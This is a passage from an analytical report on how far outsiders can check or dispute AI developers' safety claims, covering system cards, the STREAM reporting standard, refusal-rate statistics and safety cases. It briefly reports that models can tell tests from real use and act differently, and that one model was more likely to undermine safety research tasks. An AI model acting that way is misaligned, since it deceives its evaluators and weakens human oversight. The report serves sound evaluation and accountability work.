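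Mamirov and colleagues anticipate the complaint that a company could earn points just by mentioning the right topics. They reply that a topic gets full marks only if the information is "substantive, specific, and actionable", and that three separate votes make the scoring harder to game. This addresses companies that add a heading and two empty sentences, but not a company that describes a private test at length. The third version of the claim about Model M, with its 150 questions and 12 experts, would surely get "Detailed" from all three language models, even though the public still couldn't check it.

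The Index also gives some indication of how subjective this kind of scoring is. Two people independently scored all 1,300 combinations of company and indicator, and they disagreed on 138 of them, or 10.6%, even though each indicator came with written criteria. If a second scorer disagreed with Chaudhury at that rate, about six of the 61 verdicts would change. At worst, all six would change in the same direction, making the result 11% or 31% instead of 21%. The disagreement rate could well be higher, because deciding whether a sentence is ambiguous takes more judgement than deciding whether a company has named its cloud provider. Chaudhury and Mahule are each the only author of their audit, so the results of each audit depend heavily on one person's reading.

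Auditors have no agreed rubric for checking safety claims. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) adds another, with templates for other auditors to fill in. Until several people apply the same rubric to the same claims, it will be hard to tell whether different results come from the documents or the auditors.

### The GPT-5 card, claim by claim

Khuu and colleagues studied a single document, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, much more closely. Two annotators, one with a background in AI safety and the other in machine learning, listed every statement about what the model could do, what it couldn't do, or what threat OpenAI had reduced. They found 74 claims. OpenAI hadn't listed any requirements, so the annotators inferred the requirement each claim seemed to serve. A third expert, in safety-critical systems, helped them settle disagreements in about ten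 hours of meetings over three weeks. They ended up with 22 requirements.

The 22 requirements involved some guesswork, and at least one looks wrong. It is that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope". OpenAI treats a model's ability to improve AI systems as a danger and sets thresholds for it in its framework, so the company is very unlikely to have wanted to maximize that ability. Three specialists agreed on this requirement after careful reading, so either they made a mistake or OpenAI stated its position less clearly than it should have. The requirements are therefore best treated as one informed reading of the card, not as OpenAI's own goals.

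The annotators also recorded which terms OpenAI had defined and which they had to interpret for themselves. They published this extract, with the definitions shortened here:

| Term | Meaning used in the study | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe completions | Training that judges whether the answer is safe, not just whether the user's intent is | OpenAI |
| Deception | A reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions | OpenAI |
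| Jailbreak | A prompt written to get around the model's refusals | OpenAI |
| Violent attack | Collecting information for planning a physical or cyber attack | The annotators |
| Safeguard | Any protection in the model or the system around it while it runs | The annotators |
| Connector | Any external tool, such as email | The annotators |
| Sycophantic behaviour | Systematically agreeing with or flattering the user | The annotators, from Wikipedia |

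The annotators were initially unsure whether a socially biased answer was also deceptive. Under OpenAI's definition of deception it wasn't, because a biased model needn't misrepresent its reasoning, so they didn't count the bias test as evidence about deception.

OpenAI didn't define a violent attack, so they used their own definition, which includes collecting information for a cyberattack. Many people wouldn't call that violent. Suppose two outsiders tested GPT-5 on the same prompts, and one used this definition while the other counted only physical violence. They could report quite different failure rates from identical transcripts, and OpenAI could reject whichever result it disliked.

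### Five kinds of wording that block a check

The faults that Chaudhury and Khuu and colleagues describe, together with the cards discussed earlier, suggest five kinds of wording that make claims harder to check. These categories are rough, and a single sentence can have several of the faults.

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI refers to a "campaign with 12 independent PhD experts" for one of its biology tests but doesn't define "independent". The word could mean that the experts didn't work for OpenAI, that OpenAI didn't pay them, or just that they answered the questions separately. The meaning matters because OpenAI compares the model's scores with the experts' scores. Khuu and colleagues add that OpenAI didn't identify the experts or explain why it hadn't.

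A few extra words can make a claim checkable. In the model card for Llama 4, which Wan and colleagues quote, Meta put the greenhouse gas emissions from training at 1,999 tons by a "location-based" method and 0 tons by a "market-based" one, which takes account of Meta's clean-energy purchases. Because Meta named the methods, the two figures don't contradict each other, and an accountant with Meta's electricity records could check both.

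**Comparison with an unstated baseline.** OpenAI called its model Astra its "most aligned model" at launch, and Campsie and colleagues identified the phrase as hard to compare with anything. To refute it, a critic would need to know which earlier models OpenAI had in mind and how it measured alignment, because a model could be better than its predecessor at refusing dangerous requests but worse at reporting its own mistakes.

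Many safety claims only compare a model with earlier ones. Nine of the 22 requirements that Khuu and colleagues inferred are met if GPT-5 does at least as well as "previous models" on matters such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and deception. Readers can easily check such a claim if the developer publishes both scores, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.1 Thinking. But even a true comparison doesn't show whether the new model is safe enough. If the old model failed half the time, a new one that failed 45% of the time would count as an improvement.

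Some claims can't be checked because they don't state a threshold. OpenAI's phrase "improved long-horizon autonomy", from the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, is an example. Wan and colleagues found that seven of the 13 companies disclosed thresholds for unacceptable risk. A company can have thresholds in its general framework and still write individual claims that don't refer to them.

**Statement of intention.** Khuu and colleagues traced one requirement to a passage about users who become emotionally dependent on GPT-5. In their paraphrase, GPT-5 "shall include ongoing research and evaluation" of such interactions. They found nothing in the system card to support this, and it's hard to see what could, because a promise to do research can't be false on the day the company publishes it. OpenAI could make it checkable by committing to publish a given measurement by a given date.

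**Conclusion wider than the test.** Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* advises policymakers who read about an AI test to ask what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim. It also separates things a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract qualities like intelligence. A claim about an abstract quality always goes beyond the score, and the developer has to justify the extra step.

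In the "Biological and Chemical" section of the GPT-5 card, OpenAI assesses the two dangers together. Khuu and colleagues diagrammed the argument and found that the chemical half rested on one threshold assessment plus the safeguards, while the biological half had the safeguards and three further lines of evidence about how much the model could help someone. A reader who saw only the combined conclusion might assume that OpenAI had examined chemical weapons as thoroughly as biological ones.

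OpenAI's "plausible chance" claim about GPT-5.1 and cybersecurity has a similar gap. Tests can establish how a model performed with particular tools and a given amount of effort, but this claim covers whatever anyone might get the model to do. It therefore needs an argument that the testers came close to the model's limits.

Companies sometimes word a claim vaguely because they don't know how to measure a danger, not because they have something to hide. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy. It could have made up a threshold and reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was below it, but that would have made its claim more specific without making it better founded. In such cases, admitting ignorance is more useful to a regulator than giving an arbitrary number.

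An editor could fix most undefined terms and unstated baselines in an afternoon, because the company already knows what it meant. A missing threshold is harder to fix, because someone has to decide how much danger is acceptable. If the conclusion covers more than was tested, the company has to run more tests or narrow the claim.

### Are the gravest claims the least reproducible?

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) wrote *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* as a proposal to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They argue that in most of machine learning, researchers expect more disclosure when a result matters more, but that in AI safety the reverse is often true. They call this an "evidential inversion".

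They rank five types of claim by importance. The least important are ordinary results on public image collections, where researchers usually share their code and the test set is fixed. Scores on general-knowledge tests matter more and are a little harder to repeat. Next, in order, are the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, a summary of attempts to get the model's help with weapons, and a company's overall conclusion that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. They rate the reproducibility of that conclusion as "near zero".

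Claims about weapons are hard to check because the material needed to check them is dangerous. A good set of questions about making a pathogen, together with the prompts that get a model to answer them, would help an attacker. Developers therefore publish scores and summaries, which are enough to justify a release but not enough for anyone to repeat the test. The overall conclusion about risk is even harder to check, because it combines many such tests with the company's judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

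Vishwarupe and colleagues' main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute published evaluations. But Anthropic redacted important sections of its risk assessment, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the results behind the safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this case because they consider it the most cooperative disclosure now available, so other releases are presumably worse.

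The paper's ranking is a set of judgements drawn partly from the Transparency Index, not the result of scoring a sample of claims. The paper also reports that transparency fell by nine points in a year, using a weighted average of leading developers, while the Index's own average fell by 17. The argument therefore needs testing against other evidence.

Mahule's audit is evidence that safety claims are less often well supported than other claims. It found that 26.3% of safety claims were well supported, against 38.1% of all claims. The gap between safety claims and the rest must be wider, because the overall figure includes the safety claims. If a third of the 412 claims were about safety, for example, about 44% of the others would be well supported. Chaudhury's overall figure can't show whether safety claims are less well supported, because it combines claims of different kinds.

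In the Index, most companies published no risk tests. Far fewer companies published tests of risks or safeguards than of capabilities, so disclosure falls as the subject gets more serious. Among the companies that did publish, two of 12 had reproducible capability tests, one of four had reproducible risk tests, and none of three had reproducible safeguard tests. These numbers are far too small to show a trend in reproducibility.

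At the other end, the ranking may be too generous to ordinary research. In 2026, 1,221 people with AI coding agents spent 19 days trying to reproduce results from 2,226 papers accepted at ICML, another leading conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and that participants fully reproduced only 266, or 12%. Some failures may be due to the short time available. But teams contested or disproved at least one claim in 23% of the papers, which outsiders have rarely managed to do with a system card. In 242 cases, teams working on the same paper got conflicting results, so one failed attempt to reproduce a claim doesn't prove it wrong.

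The GPT-5 card has the most detail on the subject where the public can check the least. Of its 74 claims, 29 concern biological and chemical weapons, the gravest subject, while fairness and support for multiple languages get one claim each. Several of the biology tests use private questions and code. OpenAI tested fairness with BBQ, a public set of questions about social bias, so an outsider can put the same questions to the model. Samadi makes a related point in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, after reading eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The evidence most critical to a decision, Samadi writes, can stay inside the company even as the public documents grow in importance.

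On balance, the evidence suggests that developers disclose less about risks and safeguards than about capabilities, and that they support their safety claims less well. It's less clear that reproducibility falls steadily as the stakes rise.

Danger doesn't explain all of this. Wan and colleagues point out that capability scores help sell a model, while a published risk could help someone sue. The GPT-5 card fits this explanation, because OpenAI didn't define "fair" even though a definition wouldn't help an attacker. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gives companies an average score of 17% for disclosing how they meet their promises to secure model weights (the files that make up a trained model), compared with 52% across all eight of their commitments. Fear of helping thieves doesn't fully explain the low score, because some companies made new disclosures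 when Wan and colleagues asked about the same subject for the 2025 Index, and eight of the 13 ended up with credit for describing their security measures.

Reproducing a test result also doesn't show that a model behaves the same way in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a finding from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that models can now tell tests from real use and behave differently. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, every outsider who repeats the test will get the same reassuring and misleading result. Vishwarupe and colleagues want researchers to state which version of the model they tested, in what setting and with what uncertainty. Readers could then see how far the test was from real use, but they still wouldn't know how the model behaves in real use.

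Their remedy for secret evidence is more practical. A researcher who makes a safety claim in a NeurIPS paper would normally have to publish the prompts, the scoring rules and the model version. STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests, also covers much of this. If publishing these details would be dangerous, a small confidential panel would examine them instead. If even the panel couldn't see them, the researcher could report the result as background, but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release.

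A conference can't impose this on system cards, which companies publish on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that developers want the legitimacy of peer review, but a company can release a model without it. Developers could still adopt the last rule voluntarily without giving up any secrecy. The maker of Model M could keep Test T private and report the score of 31%, but it would have to drop the claim that M poses low biological risk, at least until someone else had seen the questions.

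## What must be reported about a test before outsiders can dispute its result?

Outsiders need to know a test's protocol to dispute its result, especially the number of questions and the format of the answers. Developers publish parts of the protocol for some tests. To dispute a developer's conclusion about safety, outsiders also need to know what result would have changed it. In spring 2025, none of three leading developers stated this concretely for its conclusion about chemical or biological risk.

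### The STREAM standard

The fullest list of what to report is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in six groups after taking comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but doesn't fully cover uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without an AI's help.

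| Group | Criteria | What the company must report | Condition it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test bears on, what scores would rule it in or out, a sample question | Stated link |
| Construction and scoring | 9 | Number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, how the grading worked | Stated protocol |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools, computing limits | Stated protocol |
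| Performance | 3 | Scores, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions | Refutable content |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores, or another comparison and a reason for using it | Stated link |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have falsified it, forecasts, time for review, disagreements | Stated link |

No group covers access to the test questions or the model version. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that because either may be private, outsiders may not be able to repeat a test even with a very detailed report.

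Each criterion has a minimum requirement worth half a point and a fuller one worth a whole point. For the number of questions, the minimum is to state how many the model answered. If the company used only part of a longer test, it must also give the length of the original and explain how it chose the questions. Otherwise a company could lower its model's score by keeping only the hardest questions, and readers wouldn't know. All of this has to be in one document, so a company gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the test makers' paper.

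McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold dangerous details. A company can black out the pathogen and the laboratory steps in its sample question, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. If it shows other sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that body's statement in the report, it loses no points for withholding them. A company could therefore earn full marks for material the public never sees.

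A company can also earn full marks for reporting a bad test, because STREAM scores only the reporting. For example, if a model graded the answers, the company must say whether anyone compared the model's grades with those of human experts or another automated grader. A company that made no comparison still gets the full point if it says so and briefly explains why. This seems right for a reporting standard, since critics can challenge a test much more easily once they know that nobody checked the grading.

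One criterion requires the company, at minimum, to state what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion. For the full point, the company must also say whether it registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. This criterion is closer to a falsification condition than the EU Code's foreseeable conditions, which can all concern changes after release.

In the paper's invented example, a developer tells the British and American government institutes beforehand that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five things happen:

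- The model beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It raises novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
- Testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal testing shows a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- Most of an expert panel calls for stronger safeguards.

An outsider with the right access could measure the first three. The other two depend on the developer's private tests and on a panel it chose. The three-out-of-five rule also makes the conclusion hard to overturn. If the developer reported that none of the five had happened, a critic could prove that two had, and the risk level would still stand.

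### How three reports from 2025 scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It uses 23 criteria because some of STREAM's 28 are alternatives. For example, three apply only if humans graded the answers, and another three only if a model did.

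For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one test in the three reports met the criterion at least partly. For eight, at least one test met it fully. These counts combine the best parts of all three reports, and individual tests met fewer criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

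None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three as the most notable gaps: example questions, full details of elicitation, and concrete falsification conditions. Anthropic, for instance, described a private test of 33 questions as covering "biological weapons" and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". A reader can't tell from this whether the model had to recall facts from a textbook or plan a procedure, which makes a high score hard to interpret.

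Outsiders can sometimes find missing information themselves. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues looked up human experts' scores on the same six tests in other published papers. Gemini beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the rest. Outsiders can't do this for Anthropic's 33 questions, because the questions are private and other researchers can't publish expert scores on them.

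Three people who had helped design STREAM did the scoring. Usually two of them scored each test separately, then the group settled disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment, but still think reasonable people could disagree with some scores. The reports they chose were among the most detailed of the time, so a wider sample would probably have scored lower. However, the companies had written these reports before STREAM existed.

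No published study seems to have scored the 2026 cards against STREAM, and the standard still appears to be in its first version. The nearest equivalent is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies rather than cards. It ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader set of tests and its work with a range of outside testers. As with the Transparency Index, a high grade doesn't mean outsiders could dispute a company's test results.

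### The virology test

The o3 card shows how much a single phrase can matter. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, makes the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. According to Reed and colleagues, OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this work. When SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

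The difference was in how the models had to answer. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports using 350 unpublished questions in the "single select multiple choice setting", where a model picks one correct answer. In SecureBio's recommended format, the model has to find every correct answer. On a question with five options, someone guessing at random has a 1 in 5 chance of picking a single correct answer, but only a 1 in 31 chance of picking the right set. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached a ceiling, where a better model no longer gets a better score.

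The equal scores were weak evidence of equal ability. If the two runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 59% on 350 questions is about 3.7 percentage points. One model could have been up to about seven points better without the test reliably showing it. If SecureBio used a similar number of questions, the nine-point gap it found is about 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that o3 was better.

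The phrase about single answers let outsiders explain the two sets of scores. Without it, they would have seen OpenAI report 59% and SecureBio 44% for the same model, and might have suspected that one had made a mistake. OpenAI also named the test's maker and gave the number of questions. But even with these details, SecureBio couldn't have exposed the difference between o3 and o1 without the questions and access to both models.

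OpenAI couldn't have warned readers that it was departing from SecureBio's recommended format, because it published the card before SecureBio published the format. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change. OpenAI turned another test's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, and Reed and colleagues praise it for explaining this very clearly.

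The lower of o3's two scores may be the more worrying one. o3 scored 59% in the single-answer format, about one and a half times the average human score of 40% that OpenAI gives. It scored 44% in the harder format. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review of eight developers' tests, notes that expert virologists averaged 22.1% in that format on questions in their own specialisms, about half of o3's score. The two groups of people may not be comparable, but a reader who saw only that o3's score had dropped from 59% to 44% would get the wrong impression.

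Reed and colleagues' comparison for Gemini has the same mismatch. On the virology test, they compared Gemini's single-answer score with experts' scores in the harder format, which makes the model look better than it should. They say so in a note, so readers can allow for it.

The retest showed that o3 was better than o1, but it didn't contradict OpenAI's conclusion about risk, because OpenAI had never argued that o3 was safe because it was no better than o1, or said what score on this test would be dangerous. In a 2026 assessment of an unreleased model, SecureBio reported a new record on the virology test and stated which answer formats its tests used and how much reasoning the model could do. A reader can compare that score much more safely with o3's 44% than with its 59%.

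### When does a different refusal rate refute a claim?

Suppose the maker of Model M writes that M refuses 94% of harmful requests, and an outsider tests it and finds that it refuses 90%. Whether this refutes the claim depends first on how many prompts each used. If both used *n* prompts, the standard error of the difference is √(0.94 × 0.06 / *n* + 0.90 × 0.10 / *n*). The table gives the result for several combinations.

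| Company's prompts | Outsider's prompts | Standard error of the gap | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 3.8 points | 1.0 standard error |
| 100 | 2,000 | 2.5 points | 1.6 standard errors |
| 2,000 | 100 | 3.0 points | 1.3 standard errors |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.9 points | 4.7 standard errors |

A gap of about one standard error is quite likely to be chance, while chance almost certainly doesn't explain a gap of 4.7 standard errors. The usual threshold for treating a gap as more than chance is about two standard errors, which the outsider would reach if both sides used roughly 370 prompts.

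The second row shows that if the company used only 100 prompts, its figure is so uncertain that the gap could never exceed 1.7 standard errors, however many prompts the outsider tried. If the company doesn't say how many prompts it used, the outsider can't do the calculation.

Publishing a range with each score makes it easier to see whether an outsider's result conflicts with it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance written for an international network of government evaluators, recommends a range for almost every test. In its example, a model answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% range is 74% to 89%. By the same method, the range for a 94% refusal rate is 88% to 97% with 100 prompts and 93% to 95% with 2,000. If an outsider measures a refusal rate of 90%, that result is inside the first range and well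 outside the second.

Companies also need to say what kind of range they are giving. In the o3 card, OpenAI warns that its ranges show how much the score would vary if the model tried the same problems again. They don't fully account for differences in difficulty between questions, so they can be too narrow. An outsider who wrote new questions of the same kind could easily get a score outside OpenAI's range without contradicting OpenAI's result.

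Even with 2,000 prompts on each side, the company can reply that the outsider's prompts were harder, and a small difference in the prompts could explain the gap. Suppose M refuses 94% of ordinary harmful requests but only 54% of those written as fiction. If the company's test had no fictional requests and a tenth of the outsider's prompts were fictional, the company would measure 94% and the outsider 90%. Both figures would be correct, so the outsider would have found a real weakness without showing that the company's number was false.

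If both sides use the same prompts, the company can't make this reply. The outsider can also resend each prompt that M refused in one test and answered in the other 20 more times, to see whether the difference was due to chance. If the company can't release the prompts, it could at least publish how many there were of each kind, so that an outsider could put together a similar set. It also needs to publish its marking rules, because a disagreement about whether 80 out of 2,000 replies counted as refusals would be enough to explain the four-point difference.

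### Which settings do companies leave out?

Most published results lack at least one setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test. For *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, they couldn't find at least one basic setting, such as the prompt template, the maximum answer length, or the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported comparable results, the outside groups had reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers had reported none.

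For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. If the settings are missing, nobody can tell whether such a difference comes from the setup, chance or a mistake.

These figures cover benchmarks of every kind, so they don't show how well developers report safety tests. They also depend on what the project's contributors copied into its database, and settings missing there may be in the original documents. The project's live site, EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, has lower figures. Of its about 135,000 results, 78% lack at least one setting, and the rate of disagreement between parties is 21%. The lower figures don't necessarily mean that reporting has improved, because the collection has grown and outside groups now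 supply 92% of it.

The number of attempts can matter more than any of these settings. In the o3 card, OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 46% chance of passing under that rule. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) tabulates how developers reported such choices. It also lists biology questions scored on the consensus of 32 answers and self-improvement tasks often scored on one attempt. Google DeepMind had only one test of AI research ability, and the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

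Elicitation can have an even larger effect. Meta reported weak results for one of its models on a set of cybersecurity tests. Other researchers repeated the tests with better prompting and tools, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests hadn't established that. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute thinks readers should always consider how much computing power a cyber test used, because low-budget tests can understate what a model can do.

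Even when a company reports every setting, outsiders sometimes can't reproduce them. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) describes an attempt to test several Claude models on abstract reasoning problems. Current Claude models reject any temperature setting, so outsiders can't match a stated value. The safety filter on Claude Opus 5 blocked every problem of one type, including all 27 in a pilot, even when the researchers explained that it was a benchmark. An older model, Opus 4.8, refused one of 1,080. A public model's filters can therefore block even tests that aren't about dangerous subjects.

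Researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula found several of these obstacles in one Anthropic system card. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because these depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, its own scoring methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Anthropic also offered Mythos 5 to only a few trusted partners. By the time Simula published its findings, Anthropic had shut down both models for everyone to comply with a US export-control order, so even customers couldn't rerun the tests.

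A longer card would fix few of these problems. According to Simula, Anthropic already disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compared with competitors' and whether test questions had got into the training data. But it had stopped disclosing some details about the training data and had added a safeguard that reduces performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. An outsider who got a lower score than Anthropic's might have found an error or just triggered the safeguard.

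Simula's most serious complaint is about results the card included. The UK institute had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. The model was also worse than before at resisting malicious instructions hidden in text and at handling conversations about self-harm. Simula thinks Anthropic reported these changes "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and it found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A reader could dispute that headline by comparing it with the results beneath it. But to judge how much the sevenfold increase matters, the reader would need the actual rates, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% is much less worrying than one from 10% to 70%.

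### Scores without reasons

An outsider can sometimes reproduce a score exactly and still be unable to dispute the conclusion. In mid-2025, companies published results that often looked strong and said that their models were below the danger threshold, but mostly didn't explain how they got from one to the other. The o3 card is a good example. OpenAI reported four biology tests:

| Test | Result for o3 |
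|---|---|
| Long written answers about making a biological threat | A version trained not to refuse scored above 20% in every category; OpenAI said the test was close to its ceiling |
| Virology troubleshooting | Above the average human score of 40% |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Below the experts' consensus score of 54%; all but one version also scored below the median expert, at 42% |
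| Obscure practical knowledge | Above the 80th-percentile expert, at 63%, but below the experts' consensus score of 80% |

From these four results, OpenAI concluded that o3 hadn't reached its High threshold but that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It didn't say which result kept o3 below the threshold. It may have been the third test, where o3 did worst compared with experts. If so, a critic could have challenged the conclusion by getting a better score from o3 on that test. But if OpenAI relied on an overall impression of the results, no single score would have contradicted it.

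The other two developers left similar gaps. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently help people through the hardest stages of making a weapon, without explaining how its six multiple-choice tests supported this. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, which Reed and colleagues found informative, but it didn't explain how it combined the results into a judgement.

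One of Anthropic's thresholds was also hard to understand. In a trial of whether Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, the threshold for significant additional risk was five times the score of people who had only the internet. Ho and Berg point out that the internet group scored 25%, which puts the threshold at 125%. This might make sense if scores could go above 100%, but Anthropic didn't give the range of possible scores.

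In partial defence of the companies, they may be unable to name a score at which a model becomes dangerous. As Ho and Berg argue, a poor score on a biology benchmark is reassuring but a good one is ambiguous, because the questions leave out much of the difficulty of real laboratory work. But that ambiguity also means a high score can't support a claim that the model is safe. The company can say only that it hasn't ruled the danger out, which is what Anthropic said about Opus 4. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger protections on that basis.

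Some later cards are clearer, such as the GPT-5.3-Codex card with its three cybersecurity tests. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it no longer has to explain away high scores on tests of that ability. It claims only that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, and it lists the automated tests for each danger under separate headings.

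This makes it clearer what critics can dispute. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* concentrates on the claim about experts and identifies an RNA design task from May 2026 as the most recently introduced automated test of it. But the card still has the kind of gaps that STREAM would expose. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another. Anthropic may mean only that it removed some safeguards for particular subjects. An outsider repeating a biology test would need to know which safeguards were still on.

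### Why do developers leave things out?

Developers have good reasons to withhold test questions that are dangerous or that future models could learn from. The Canadian guidance adds methods of getting past safeguards to the list of things to withhold. It suggests that evaluators publish how they created and checked a dangerous set of questions, perhaps with invented examples, and share more with governments and other trusted bodies. It also warns that withholding a few questions isn't enough to stop models from learning the answers, because a developer could use the published ones to generate similar training material.

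Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may also see their elicitation methods as commercially valuable. Like STREAM, they propose showing the details to an independent body. They note that OpenAI published a redacted sample question in 2024.

Like Wan and colleagues, Ho and Berg doubt that safety concerns explain every omission, because developers also leave out harmless facts such as the range of possible scores or who tried to break the safeguards. The number of prompts in a refusal test also seems unlikely to help an attacker. Ho and Berg add that a company has an incentive to test weakly or report little, since finding a danger would oblige it to take costly precautions.

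Falsification conditions reveal little that is dangerous, but they are a harder case because a company may not know how it would weigh unexpected results. Reed and colleagues accept that the science is too young for rigid rules, so they propose that companies publish in advance an "indicative" set of results that would suggest a higher risk, while remaining free to change their interpretation later.

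A reported threshold can help outsiders dispute a result even if it isn't binding. In 2026, Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals could run campaigns to influence people, and the model scored in the range associated with a higher level of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed to have reached its ceiling and used simulated people instead of real ones. Anthropic must have known about the simulated people before it ran the test, so their use is a weak reason to discount the score afterwards. But because Anthropic reported the range, readers know that the model reached it and can judge Anthropic's reasons for discounting the score.

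## Does a safety case expose its claims to refutation better than a card does?

Outsiders can usually see where to challenge a developer's conclusion more easily in a safety case than in a card, because a safety case requires the developer to explain how its evidence supports that conclusion. In 2026, six outsiders using only public documents found serious gaps in one of Google DeepMind's safety cases. But more detail would have closed only some of those gaps, and engineers in older industries have written long safety cases that were badly wrong.

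### How a safety case is built

A safety case is usually laid out as a tree, with the claim the developer wants to establish at the top, narrower sub-claims below it, and evidence such as test results at the bottom. Each link needs a reason why the lower items support the higher one. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a strict version in which the sub-claims should guarantee the claim above them wherever possible. This often requires a "side claim" stating what else must be true, for example that the developer has listed every hazard.

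A defeater is a stated doubt that would break part of the argument. It can challenge the truth of a claim, the quality of the evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give an invented example about new kinds of cyberattack. One branch of it goes roughly like this:

- **Claim:** The developer will detect any new kind of attack and take the model offline within 7 days.
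- **Sub-claims:** Monitoring detects the attack within 1 day. Staff revise the safety case within 5 more days. They take the model offline within 1 day of finding that its top claim no longer holds.
- **Side claim:** These steps follow one another without delay.
- **Evidence for the last sub-claim:** The emergency procedure worked in a test, and the test was realistic.

An outsider could challenge this in several places. A single new kind of attack that went unnoticed for two days would refute the sub-claim about monitoring. If the developer had tested the procedure only once, the evidence would be weak. Barrett and colleagues add a defeater of their own, evidence that staff wouldn't follow the procedure under pressure. The test result would still be accurate but would no longer show what would happen in an emergency. The side claim also looks weak, because the three time limits add up to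 exactly seven days. If each step took as long as allowed, an hour's delay between steps would make the claim false.

In a card, the developer might write only that it "can respond rapidly to new cyber threats and has tested its emergency procedure". A critic would have to guess how fast "rapidly" is and whether the developer was relying on monitoring, the procedure or something else. Khuu and colleagues' annotators had to reconstruct the GPT-5 card's argument in this way, and they got at least one requirement wrong. Even when a critic reconstructs the argument well, the developer can reply that it never made that argument, which it can't do if it wrote the argument out itself in a safety case.

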